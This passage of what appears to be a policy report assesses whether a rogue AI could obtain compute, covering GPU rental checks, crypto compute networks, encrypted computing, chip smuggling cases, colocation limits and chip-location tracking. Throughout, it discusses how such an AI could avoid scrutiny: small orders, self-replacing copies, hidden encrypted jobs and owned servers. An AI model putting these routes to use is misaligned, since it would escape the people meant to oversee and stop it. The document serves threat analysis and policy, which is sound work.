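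| Ownership and end-use questionnaire | Sale of controlled compute | Export violations | Declared owners, location and use | Control without ownership; whether the answers are true |
| End-user certificate | Controlled GPUs, by contract or online | Export violations, unauthorised resale | A recorded promise and a right to cut off access | Whether the customer keeps the promise |

Providers check identity most closely when a customer wants controlled chips or a long contract, because those deals can lose the provider a great deal of money or break export law. A short rental of a few GPUs carries little of either risk. This suits ordinary commerce, but it means the amount of checking depends on the provider's risk, not on the harm a customer could do to others. An AI system trying only to keep running could stay within small orders, but training a large model would require the contracts that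 bring the closest scrutiny.

### How many companies a rule would have to reach

The number of GPU clouds is growing quickly. SemiAnalysis counted 124 for an early article and 169 for its first *ClusterMAX* ratings, and its count most recently rose from 209 to 323 in less than 11 months. Nanos and colleagues reviewed 77 of the 323 and rated only 19 Bronze or better. Another 15 earned a "Participation Ribbon", for companies that do the bare minimum.

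In *ClusterMAX 2.0*, Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) rated 84 of the 209 GPU rental providers they knew of and estimated that those 84 made up 95% of the market by volume, which left about 5% for the other 125. If the market is still this concentrated, a rule that bound about 80 companies would cover nearly all rented GPUs.

That would do a lot to stop anyone from renting a training cluster unnoticed, because few of the small providers could supply one. It would do less to stop a buyer who needs only two GPUs, or even 18. Small providers may have more than enough for such a buyer even if their market share looks negligible, so the rule would have to cover them too. Each would need staff or a contractor to do the checking, and the cost per customer would be highest where the orders are smallest.

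SemiAnalysis encourages providers to use its rating criteria when they develop their services, so a voluntary customer-verification standard could in principle spread through such ratings. But the criteria come from interviews with well over 200 people who rent GPUs and describe the features those customers expect. Few customers are likely to ask for closer checks on themselves, and a provider that added them alone would risk losing business to a competitor with a faster sign-up.

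Marketplaces are an exception to the problem of supervising so many providers. A regulator couldn't realistically supervise the hundreds of individuals who may rent out GPUs through a marketplace. But the site opens the accounts and takes the money, so a duty placed on the site would cover every host that uses it.

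## How much usable capacity do token-paid networks have?

Among token-paid networks, io.net advertises about 320,000 GPUs and Aethir more than 400,000 units of GPU capacity, but customers can use far fewer. Akash, a smaller network, had a few hundred GPUs in the first half of 2026. Io.net and Aethir probably have several thousand usable GPUs each, including consumer gaming cards. Several thousand GPUs can run many copies of a small model, but few copies of one the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Any host can also shut down a job, and can read it unless the hardware encrypts it.

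### From a bid to a running job

Akash runs a reverse auction, in which sellers compete for a buyer. MEXC's *AKT After the AI Rally* (2026), a reposted Crypto Daily article, describes the process, which goes roughly as follows:

1. The customer posts a description of the job, with the software to run, the hardware it needs and a price.
2. Hosts with suitable hardware bid for the job.
3. The customer and one host agree a lease, which the blockchain records. The customer's money waits in escrow.
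4. The host runs the software and earns payment for as long as the lease lasts.

Since 23 March 2026, smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) have handled currency conversion on Akash. According to TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*, which summarises a report by the research firm Messari, the customer's payment buys Akash's own token, AKT, on the open market and destroys it. The system then issues ACT, a token with a fixed dollar value that nobody can trade. At settlement, the host exchanges its ACT for AKT at the current price. Customers can therefore budget in dollars even though the network uses a volatile token.

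Other networks are less open. Own Your Mind's *io.net*, a critical review from spring 2026, calls io.net a centralised marketplace with a token, because the company runs the matching, billing and verification. A host installs io.net's software and deposits at least 200 IO tokens per chip, worth about $23 at the token price in the review, with larger deposits for better GPUs. The host must then pass a 12-hour stress test and stay online for at least five hours a day. Hosts earn hourly rewards as well as payment for any jobs.

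Render sends graphics and AI jobs to GPU owners at set or market rates. Bittensor has many subnets, each with its own rules for scoring and paying machines. Hosts on one subnet trained Covenant-72B over the internet.

Hourly rewards help a new network attract hosts before it has customers, but they also pay people for hardware that does nothing useful. *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts* (Uko, 2026) reports on a study of Pearl, a cryptocurrency whose miners are supposed to do AI work. The study found that the GPUs were multiplying random matrices, and the protocol does not check whether the work comes from real training or inference. The 112 megawatts works out to 350 watts per GPU, the RTX 3090's rated draw, so the study probably estimated either the power use or the number of GPUs from the other.

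### The fake GPUs of April 2024

In April 2024, io.net was about to give free tokens to people who had supplied GPUs. This attracted a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many participants. Chainspot reports that on 27 April the investor Martin Shkreli posted four different counts of io.net's GPUs. A customer trying to deploy a job saw 7,648, and Shkreli counted 11,107 by hand in the network's public listing. The other two counts were 69,415 and 564,306.

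Ahmad Shadid, io.net's founder and chief executive, published an explanation the next day. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* quotes him as saying that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect ten days earlier. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports that some cheats used virtual GPUs that other people were selling for the purpose, and others used leaked user IDs to make fake machines appear in the listing.

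Io.net's first tests left 120,000 "verified" machines, but cheats had beaten those tests too. Shadid's final count was about 12,000 real, active GPUs that customers could join into clusters, or 2% of the largest figure Shkreli had found. ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* reports that active connections fell from 600,000 to 10,000 partly because real hosts went offline when a security change required them to restart and update their software.

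After the attack, io.net's dashboard began showing connected machines separately from those that had passed a computing test, according to Cryptonews' *Io.net CEO Details Recent Sybil Attack and New Security Measures*. Io.net also planned identity checks for its enterprise hosts. The current deposit and 12-hour test make it more expensive to register a fake GPU. But the test only shows that a machine could do the work on the day it was tested, so the total number of machines that have passed can keep growing as hosts pass once and then leave.

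Own Your Mind reports that io.net had 327,000 registered GPUs in 2026, of which about 6,720 passed verification on a given day. That is again about 2%, although this time most of the rest may be real machines that were offline. blocmates similarly reports 320,000 "verified" GPUs but close to 7,000 GPUs and CPUs ready for larger clusters.

### Claimed, available and rented

| Network | Advertised | Available or verified | Rented |
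|---|---|---|---|
| Akash | More than 1,000 GPUs deployed in 2025 | 334 on average in early 2026; 249 in June | 84 on average in early 2026; 119 in June |
| io.net | 320,000 to 327,000 GPUs | About 6,720 verified daily, spring 2026 | Revenue equal to about 900 H100s, early 2025 |
| Aethir | 430,000 containers, April 2026 | "Thousands" of data-centre GPUs | Revenue equal to about 7,000 H100s, autumn 2025 |
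| Bittensor, the Covenant-72B subnet | – | – | About 136 B200s on average during the run |

Akash is the easiest to measure because its leases are public. The network had 58 active hosts in the first quarter of 2026, and customers were using a quarter of its GPUs by TokenPost's averages, although Messari's own utilisation figure is 33.7%. IndieBuidl's *Akash Network AKT* (2026) recorded 249 GPUs on 23 June, with 119 in use. AMBCrypto (2026) put the number available that month at 217.

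Most leases on Akash are small. Customers signed 43,540 leases in the first quarter and paid $253,250, or about $5.80 per lease. On average, 583 leases were active at once, so the average lease lasted a little over a day. At the October price of $2.74 an hour, the quarter's revenue would have been enough to rent 43 H100s for three months.

According to Akash's quarterly report, *Akash Network* (Javed, 2026), its AkashML service for running open models processed 1.7 billion tokens of text a day, or about 20,000 a second. In SemiAnalysis' tests of Kimi K3, three or four B300s handled that much, though it would take more of the older chips. Customers have bought $5 million of compute on Akash in total, which is less than a month's on-demand rent for 1,024 B300s.

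The number of GPUs on Akash fell by more than half in one quarter, and there are two plausible reasons. One is that subsidies had kept many of them there. According to a funding proposal on Polkachu, a site that tracks blockchain votes, the company behind Akash brought in over 1,100 high-end GPUs through incentive programmes. The proposal is for community money to extend the contracts for H100s, H200s and A100s so that the network does not lose capacity. The second reason is the GPU shortage of early 2026, when a data centre with idle H100s could easily find a better-paying customer elsewhere. If the shortage was the main cause, Akash has the fewest GPUs to offer when ordinary clouds are turning buyers away, and some hosts may have returned in the looser market of November 2026.

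Aethir (2025) reported 435,000 containers, 340 million compute hours and $39.8 million in revenue for the third quarter of 2025. A container is a unit of rented capacity and need not match a whole GPU. Running all quarter, the containers would have supplied 960 million hours, so customers used about 35% of them. Customers paid 12 cents an hour on average, while an H100 cost about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 even on a one-year contract, so most of those hours must have been on much weaker or smaller units. At an on-demand price of about $2.60 an hour, the revenue would have paid for about 7,000 H100s running non-stop. This fits the claim in Aethir (2026) that its network includes thousands of H100s, H200s, B200s and B300s, but Aethir's figures are all self-reported.

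The same method gives a similar result for io.net. Its reported revenue of $5.7 million in the first quarter of 2025 would have paid for about 900 H100s for the whole quarter at $3 an hour each. It probably rented out more GPUs than that, but cheaper ones, because its hosts supply everything from gaming cards to H100s. Nobody has independently audited io.net's revenue, according to Own Your Mind.

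The best indication of capacity on Bittensor's compute subnets is the Covenant-72B run, which used an average of about 136 B200s. Some participants may have rented their GPUs from ordinary clouds, in which case those GPUs were not new supply. The capacity of Render and Nosana, another GPU marketplace, is harder to estimate. TXID News reports that Render has concentrated on graphics rather than AI inference.

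SemiAnalysis tested several networks for its 2025 ratings and had trouble renting anything at all. In *Akash Network*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel describe requesting one H200 and finding no H100s or H200s available. They then requested an RTX 4090, a consumer card, and gave up after a few hours without a bid. Their companion review, *Aethir*, reports that buyers had to fill in a form and concludes that the network "has not taken off yet for AI". SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* puts both networks in its "Underperforming" tier. The tests involved one customer on one occasion, before the worst of the shortage, and the leases on Akash show that others do get GPUs.

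### What the capacity can run

A consumer card's memory limits it to small models. The RTX 3090 and 4090 have 24 gigabytes, and the 5090 has 32. A 27-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits takes 13.5 gigabytes, so it fits on any of them with room for working memory. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next takes 90 gigabytes, so it needs at least four 4090s in one machine, with almost no room to spare. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need 59 of those cards for its weights alone, so in practice it needs a data-centre server. Splitting a model between homes would avoid the memory limit, but processing each piece of text would then require sending data over slow internet links.

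Akash has historically relied on data-centre operators. In February 2026 it opened Homenode, which lets owners of 4090s, 5090s and RTX 6000 Ada workstation cards rent them out from home. In *Akash Launches Early Access for Homenode, Bringing Decentralized Compute to Everyday Devices*, Akash Network also invites operators of small colocated setups and former mining hardware to join. Homenode could add many hosts, but they would be useful only for models that fit on one or a few cards.

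Akash could not supply 10,000 H100-equivalents, the level at which METR starts to worry about a rogue population. Its 249 GPUs would be 2.5% of that even if all were H100s. Adding io.net's 6,720 daily verified GPUs and the 7,000 H100s implied by Aethir's revenue gives about 14,000. This total is generous because it counts gaming cards as H100s and assumes that a buyer could push out existing customers.

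Pearl is the best evidence that these networks could grow quickly. If the study's estimate is right, token rewards attracted 320,000 cards of roughly RTX 3090 class, each able to hold one copy of a 27-billion-parameter model. Uko also reports a 38% jump in GPU rental costs. Consumer cards are plentiful and their owners respond to payment, so a buyer with enough money might attract many more cards than are listed today. But the buyer would have to outbid miners and would still be limited to small models.

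### How long a host stays

Hosts on these networks can disappear at short notice. Io.net requires them to be online for only five hours a day. MEXC advises customers to assume that hosts will fail, save their progress regularly and set up software that automatically moves a job to a new host. In *Clore*, a review of a network supplied by hobbyists and small miners, Nanos, Nishball and Patel had problems even signing up.

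As with spot rentals, an operator running many separate copies of a model loses only one when a host leaves, and can start another elsewhere from the same weights. Javed describes a hackathon project called AkashGuard, which checks its services every 30 seconds, closes any that fail and rents replacements without human help. A rogue AI could manage its copies in a similar way, as long as it had money and other hosts were bidding. On a network with 130 free GPUs, finding other hosts may be harder than getting the money.

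### What a host can read or stop

A host controls the machine, so in an ordinary rental it can look inside a customer's job. In *Confidential Compute Comes to Akash* (July 2026), Akash's founder, Greg Osuri, acknowledges that customers used to rely on a host's reputation, on audits and on the assumption that operators had no time or reason to look. He says that was acceptable for a game server but not for medical records or valuable model weights. The risk is even greater for a rogue AI, because a host could copy its weights, read its plans or take the keys to its cryptocurrency, and the AI would have little legal recourse.

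Confidential computing reduces this risk by running the job in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine whose memory the processor encrypts. The host's operating system and administrators therefore see only scrambled data. Akash's version also encrypts the traffic between the processor and the GPU.

Encryption helps only if the customer can confirm that it is on, a check called attestation, because a dishonest host could lie about it. According to Akash Network's documentation, the customer sends the host a random number, and the hardware returns a signed report that includes it, so the customer knows the report is new. The customer then checks the signature against certificates from AMD, Intel or Nvidia, which the host cannot forge.

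Osuri's demonstration in July 2026 left out attestation, and Akash was still building tools to make attestation routine. Akash's documentation labels the whole encrypted-computing feature experimental. Only hosts with suitable hardware can bid for encrypted jobs, and Osuri warns that customers may receive no bids. Io.net offers encrypted computing on H100s, H200s and B200s, which are data-centre chips, so it probably excludes the home graphics cards that make up much of the advertised capacity.

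Older data-centre chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, also have a security gap. The links between these GPUs are unencrypted, which could expose data when a model is too large for one chip. Blackwell chips encrypt those links. Encrypted transfers to a Hopper GPU run at about 4 gigabytes a second, but filling an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory at that speed takes only 20 seconds.

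Unmitigated Risk (2026), a blog by a security specialist who supports the technology, warns that researchers find more weaknesses in it every year and that attestation does not work at scale. A host with physical possession of the machine and plenty of time is hard to defend against. Encryption makes casual snooping much harder, but a customer with very valuable weights would still take a risk by using an unknown host.

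A host can still turn off a machine running an encrypted job, and can see how much hardware the job uses, how long it runs and how much data it sends. But the host can't see the content, which makes it harder for an honest host to notice that a customer is running something dangerous. A rogue AI could get the same protection a hospital would use for its records, if it found a host with the right chips.

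### Customer checks and the law

The networks publish far more about testing hosts than about identifying customers. Akash's first-quarter report, its documentation on encrypted computing and Aethir's review of 2025 do not mention sanctions. These are marketing and technical documents, and companies normally put sanctions rules in their terms of service, so the omission is weak evidence about what the networks do.

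The degree of central control varies. Own Your Mind gives Io.net a low score for "freedom" because, it reports, Io.net can remove hosts, block devices and refuse service. The same powers would allow Io.net to act on a sanctions list or a report of abuse. Aethir asks buyers to fill in a form, so it can at least ask who they are. It also supplies capacity to Axe Compute, a Nasdaq-listed company that sells by contract and must account to investors and regulators. Aethir's *Axe Compute's AI Infrastructure Play* (2026) puts Axe's expected income from signed agreements at $835,000 a month, equivalent to about 420 H100s rented at $2.74 an hour.

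The company behind Akash can close accounts on its own website, where customers pay by card, but the network is open to anyone. Outside the website, individual hosts decide whether to serve a customer. There were only about 60 hosts in June 2026, few enough for an authority to contact each one. That would become much harder if Homenode brought in thousands of households as hosts.

Many hosts are ordinary businesses. SemiAnalysis rented two machines through GPU.net, another crypto-based marketplace, and found that one was in a Montreal data centre run by Hyperstack and the other in a Melbourne data centre run by SharonAI. Both companies also sell GPU time directly. Such hosts are still subject to Canadian or Australian law when customers pay in tokens, and to US export rules where they apply to the chips. But as with resold capacity, the data centre operator may know only which marketplace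 the customer came from, and the marketplace operator may have only an account to identify the customer by.

A person renting out a gaming PC is subject to sanctions law too, but has no compliance staff and may never learn who the customer was. The GPUs most useful to a large AI operation are the least likely to be rented out by such individuals, because B300 servers and H100 clusters need data-centre power and cooling. An authority with power over the data centres would therefore cover most of the capacity that can run a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, and would mainly miss consumer cards that run small models.

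## Can the chips be bought instead, and where would they run?

A company can order a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips for about $600,000, but in November 2026 delivery took six to nine months. If the server is in constant use, owning it becomes cheaper than renting after about ten months. One server fits in an ordinary data centre, but a buyer with about 17 needs space that has to be leased by negotiation, and even one of Nvidia's largest systems needs special cooling. Smugglers have used money to get large numbers of chips past a legal ban, but they also needed companies, warehouses and many people.

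### From Nvidia to the buyer

Nvidia designs its chips and contractors make them, mostly in Taiwan. Server makers such as Dell, HPE and Super Micro then build the chips into complete machines. The largest cloud companies order directly from the makers, while smaller customers usually go through distributors and resellers. Each extra company in the chain may know only its direct customer, as with rented capacity.

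Buyers mainly choose between a server with eight GPUs and a rack-scale system, such as the GB300 rack with 72. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports Chinese prices of up to $3.4 million for a B300 server, five to six times the US price. That implies a US price of about $570,000 to $680,000, or $71,000 to $85,000 per GPU. At the same price per GPU, a GB300 rack would cost $5.1 million to $6.1 million. This is a rough estimate because a rack has different cooling and many more links between its chips.

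New B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks and GB300 rack orders take 14 to 26, according to Taiwan's Commercial Times, as relayed by Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia B300 Orders Now Face Waits of Up to 40 Weeks*. Suppliers expect to fill most orders from the past two quarters in the second or third quarter of 2027. Renting is currently faster, since a customer could reserve 20,000 GB300s for February.

The memory shortage also makes the final price uncertain. Nvidia's biggest customers have heard that servers with its AI chips will cost over 15% more from early 2027 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%*). Some buyers have had to pay up to 45% more months after signing a contract (Ferreira, 2026, *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%*), and HPE and Dell are reportedly among the companies raising prices (Amir, 2026, *AI server giants including HPE, Dell and more are reportedly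 hiking prices*). Financial firms paid anyway because they valued the compute. A buyer that can afford only the original price could lose its place in the queue.

Buying used servers avoids the queue. They come from clouds and other companies replacing older machines, usually through brokers and often without the maker's warranty. In 2026, however, owners had little reason to sell. At the late-November price of $2.95 per GPU-hour, an H100 server rented out full-time brings in about $17,200 a month. If power and space cost $2,600 a month, the owner clears about $176,000 a year and will want much more than that for the machine.

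### How many chips have got past the ban on China

The US has restricted exports of Nvidia's best chips to China since October 2022, but buyers there have kept getting them. Researchers have measured this trade better than any other purchases of chips outside permitted channels, though their estimates still differ widely because smugglers hide their sales.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, built a statistical model that extrapolates from known cases. CNAS (2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training compute that China acquired that year and 6% of its inference compute.

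Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates a total of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million). The median is about a third of all the AI compute in China, 3% of the world's, and 66 times the level at which METR would start to worry about a rogue population.

Epoch AI reached the figure in two ways and combined them:

1. It added up the alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced the sum for allegations that might be false and for chips that might not have arrived, and raised it for smuggling that nobody had noticed. The median was about 530,000.
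2. It multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, then added chips that bypass those sellers. The median was about 700,000.

The estimated total of smuggled chips depends most on the detection rate. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have noticed about a quarter of the smuggled chips, but allows for a range of 10% to 80%. At 10%, the true total is ten times the number they have found, and at 80% it is only 25% larger than that number. Epoch AI bases its central value on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but server smuggling may be easier or harder to hide than either.

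A third estimate, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, is 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The three estimates are close, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for its count of sellers. All three also rely on many of the same news reports and indictments.

Epoch AI finds that these chips resell in China for roughly 1.5 to 2 times the server maker's price. In one case, about $50 million of hardware sold for $103 million, and in another, $180 million of hardware sold for $230 million. The five- to sixfold price in November 2026 suggests that smuggling has become harder, though it is the top of the range and applies to one of the newest chips. Long waits for legal orders probably raise the price too.

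At late-November rents, $3.4 million would rent an eight-GPU B300 server for almost four and a half years. Few buyers would pay that much for a smuggled server if they could rent freely, but the new BIS rule on remote access makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent. A smuggler who sells one server at five times its US price can lose three others on the way and still make money.

### Four prosecutions

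The largest case is hundreds of times the size of the smallest. The figures come from four Department of Justice announcements: *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026), and a release on a Florida case. These figures are allegations except where a defendant has pleaded guilty.

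| Case | Goods | Period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers, New York | $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia, with at least $510 million of them sent on to China within a few weeks | 2024 to 2025 | Three people charged in March 2026; one has pleaded guilty |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, exported or nearly exported | October 2024 to May 2025 | A businessman and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025; two more men charged |
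| Earthmade Computer, California | More than $300 million of servers | 2023 to 2024 | The owner arrested in October 2026 |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s | September 2023 to November 2025 | Four people charged in November 2025 |

The Super Micro case shows how much a seller's own checks can miss. The company's compliance team visited the buyer in August 2025 and counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors say these were non-working replicas and that the real servers were already in China. They also have surveillance footage from the day before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. By the time of the indictment three months later, the buyer had placed all $2.5 billion of its orders. Epoch AI points out that BIS had put a hold on shipments to that buyer long before the indictment, so the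 authorities were suspicious well before the public knew.

*Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) reported in October that one of the three defendants, a broker, had admitted his part. His plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. Of the other two, a co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty, and a former manager of its Taiwan office is at large. Prosecutors have charged neither Super Micro nor Nvidia.

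In Operation Gatekeeper, federal authorities detained some of the equipment before it left the country. They seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash, less than a third of the value of the goods. The main defendant and his company also received over $50 million from China in traceable bank transfers. In the Florida case, two shipments got through, and law enforcement stopped the third and fourth, according to Fortune (2025).

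The California arrest came about two years after the alleged exports, which ran from 2023 to 2024 according to CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026). The other cases reached court faster, but the authorities acted mostly after the chips had gone. Enforcement this slow can't stop a purchase, and it matters mainly because it makes the next seller more careful.

Chipmakers' own staff can be involved in smuggling. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 B300 servers and called a senior manager at Nvidia the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). EconoTimes reports that, according to the indictment, 74 of the servers entered China.

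All of these schemes needed people to sign orders, receive goods and handle payments, and investigators could arrest and question those people. A rogue AI would need such people too, but it would have less need to smuggle, because export controls depend mainly on where the chips go and who is behind the company buying them. Export controls don't apply when an ordinary American company buys a server and runs it in Ohio, whoever gives the company its instructions.

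### Power, cooling and people

A small model can run on hardware that needs no data centre. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 workstation card has 96 gigabytes of memory, so two can hold Qwen3.8-Flash-Next at 4 bits with plenty of room left. Together they use about 1.2 kilowatts at full load, which an ordinary office circuit can supply. These cards are also in short supply, and Faisal puts the wait for new orders at more than 26 weeks.

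Nvidia rates its own eight-GPU H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts and the B300 version at about 14, which is more than ten average American homes use. An eight-GPU server weighs well over 100 kilograms and is too loud to work beside. In a colocation data centre, it sits in a locked rack or cage. Contracts often run for one to three years, and the operator normally checks the identity of anyone who enters.

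Most colocation racks were built for 5 to 10 kilowatts. Operators can cool denser racks with air, but at around 40 or 50 kilowatts they usually need to bring liquid to the chips. A GB300 rack draws about 140 kilowatts, so even a single rack needs liquid cooling. It also weighs more than a tonne, and many older floors cannot hold it.

For eight-GPU servers, the total power sets the limit. Operators commonly sell space by the rack to small customers and negotiate a lease with large ones. If the change comes at about 250 kilowatts, the sum is:

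largest ordinary purchase = 250 kW ÷ 14 kW per server ≈ 17 servers

Seventeen B300 servers hold 136 GPUs and cost about $11 million. They could run between 330 and 1,100 Kimi agents, depending on how much each agent reads. The same amount of power could instead run 24 H100 servers, which hold 192 GPUs. The threshold varies between operators, and in a crowded market even 100 kilowatts may be hard to find.

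| Purchase | GPUs | Power | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two workstation cards | 2 | 1.2 kW | An office |
| One H100 server | 8 | 10 kW | One colocation rack |
| One B300 server | 8 | 14 kW | One dense rack, or the power allowance of two ordinary ones |
| 17 B300 servers | 136 | 240 kW | About the limit of ordinary colocation |
| One GB300 rack | 72 | 140 kW | A site with liquid cooling |
| 128 B300 servers | 1,024 | 1.8 MW | A negotiated lease |
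| 1,250 H100 servers | 10,000 | 13 MW | A whole building |
| 20,000 H100 servers, enough for Grok 4's run in 90 days | 160,000 | 204 MW | A campus with its own grid connection |

These figures leave out cooling and most of the network equipment. A data center operator leasing out several megawatts will want to see the tenant's accounts and often a parent-company guarantee, much as a neocloud does for a long rental. A buyer could avoid such a lease by spreading the servers out. At 24 servers per site, the 10,000 H100s in METR's threshold would take about 52 sites, each with its own contract and deliveries. Servers spread out this way would be suited only to running separate copies of a model.

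Someone has to unpack the servers, install them and connect the cables. Data centres sell this work by the hour as "remote hands", so an owner can manage a few servers without visiting, and the technicians don't need to know what the machines are for. Larger orders attract more attention. Epoch AI describes a $120 million purchase for a Chinese appliance company that was so large that Nvidia staff had to inspect the site to make sure the equipment was properly installed.

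Hardware also breaks. While training a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta's engineers counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and traced about three-quarters of them to hardware. At that rate, a cluster of 1,024 H100s would have a hardware fault every two or three days. A restart fixes some faults, but others require someone to replace a part.

### Owning or renting

A buyer pays for years of use on the first day and then only for hosting. The purchase pays for itself after:

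break-even time = purchase price ÷ (monthly rent − monthly hosting cost)

Take a B300 server at $625,000, the middle of the US range. Renting eight B300s on demand at $10.85 an hour costs about $63,400 a month. Hosting a 14-kilowatt server costs $3,500 a month if the data centre charges $250 per kilowatt for power and space, which is an assumption. The sum is:

$625,000 ÷ ($63,400 − $3,500) ≈ 10.4 months

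Doubling the hosting price adds less than a month, because electricity and space are cheap next to the chips. Server prices and rents matter far more.

| Change | Break-even time |
|---|---|
| None | 10 months |
| Server costs 15% more | 12 months |
| Server costs 45% more | 15 months |
| Rents fall by half, or the owner needs the server only half the time | 22 months |
| Buyer pays the $3.4 million asked in China | Almost five years |

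A buyer must also wait for delivery. A server ordered in December 2026 would arrive between June and September 2027 and, if rents held, pay for itself between April and July 2028. Rents may fall, though, because SpaceX and others plan to add a great deal of rental capacity in 2027.

By the same formula, a used H100 server pays for itself within a year only if it costs less than $176,000, which is what its current owner could clear by renting it out for that year. A seller who expects rents to stay high would want more than that, so the buyer would be betting that the H100 has well over a year of good rents left.

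The up-front cost rules out many buyers who could afford to rent. Servers with 1,024 B300s cost $80 million, while a one-year contract to rent the same number of chips requires a deposit of about $22 million. Total spending over the year is similar, at $85 million for the owner, including hosting, and about $90 million for the renter. The owner would also need to buy a fast network to train a single model on the servers. But the owner can sell the servers at the end of the year, and if they sell for half of what they cost, the year's compute has cost about $45 million.

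The resale price of GPUs depends on the market, and an owner in a hurry will get less. Selling them is also slower than selling cryptocurrency, because the buyer has to collect the machines. Even so, rising rents for older chips have helped GPUs hold their value in 2026.

Owning chips gives more protection against being cut off than renting them. A cloud company can close an account within minutes, and the customer keeps only data stored elsewhere. A colocation operator can cut the power just as fast, and contracts usually allow this for unpaid bills or illegal use. But the machines still belong to the customer, who can normally collect them after settling the bill and set them up elsewhere. The move takes days at best and requires people, a truck and another data centre with spare power.

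The owner also controls the software on the server, so the operator sees power use and network traffic but cannot inspect the job for suspicious activity, whereas a hyperscaler could in principle. But police can seize a server at a known address much more easily than a set of rented GPUs that can change every day. Ownership is therefore most attractive to a rogue AI where the authorities are unwilling to act, or before anyone knows there is a reason to look.

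### Chips that report where they are

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would help enforce US export rules by requiring a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays reporting from MIT Technology Review, the draft allows verification through site inspections, company statements or signals from the chip itself.

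The Super Micro case is a warning about the first two. Prosecutors say that the buyer signed false statements about who would use the servers, and that an inspection counted thousands of machines that did not work. A signal from the chip is harder to fake because it relies on physics. A trusted server asks for a reply signed with the chip's secret key, as in attestation, and measures how long it takes. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so:

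greatest possible distance = 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip that replies in 8 milliseconds is at most 800 kilometres away. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Beijing needs at least 45 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, whatever software it runs. Slow networks can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer. The method needs trusted servers near the places where chips should be. It fails if someone extracts the secret key or keeps the chip offline, although a chip that stops answering is a reason to investigate.

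The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives reacted differently in private. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays his account that they never put anything in writing but responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster has a reason to present the bill as feasible, but some of the technology it needs already exists, since Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can sign attestation reports.

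Nvidia's existing product, Fleet Intelligence, is software that data-centre operators can choose to install to monitor their own GPUs. An honest cloud company might use it to find missing machines, but a smuggler would not install it. Nvidia has also publicly opposed putting remote off-switches in its chips, so even a chip that reported its location would keep working in the wrong country.

Congress may soon pass new chip controls as part of the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. In mid-November, senators were considering adding three chip-security bills to it, including the Chip Security Act. On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three export-control bills, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class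 chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress had not yet released the text of the defence bill, so it was still unclear how strong any location requirement would be or when it would start.

Location checks would do more against smuggling than against a rogue AI, because a server bought for a data centre in Ohio and running there would pass every check. Once investigators suspected a particular buyer, the checks would help them find its machines quickly and notice if any moved. But the checks would miss many of the chips already sold, which are the ones a buyer would find second-hand, unless Nvidia could add the feature to them.

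## How much rental supply have former cryptocurrency miners added?

Former cryptocurrency miners have added a lot of data-centre capacity, but very little that a short-term renter can use. By July 2026, former Bitcoin miners had signed AI deals covering about 7.5 gigawatts of power, and by August they had built roughly a quarter of what they had leased. Almost all of this capacity is leased to large technology companies and AI developers for five to 25 years. Some of the graphics cards that once mined Ethereum now serve AI customers as well, but most can run only small models.

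### Two kinds of mining hardware

Some cryptocurrencies use mining to decide who adds the next batch of transactions to the blockchain. Miners' computers run guesses through a fixed formula until a result meets a target, and the first miner to succeed earns new coins. Miners earn more when they can make more guesses per unit of electricity, so they look for hardware that runs that formula efficiently.

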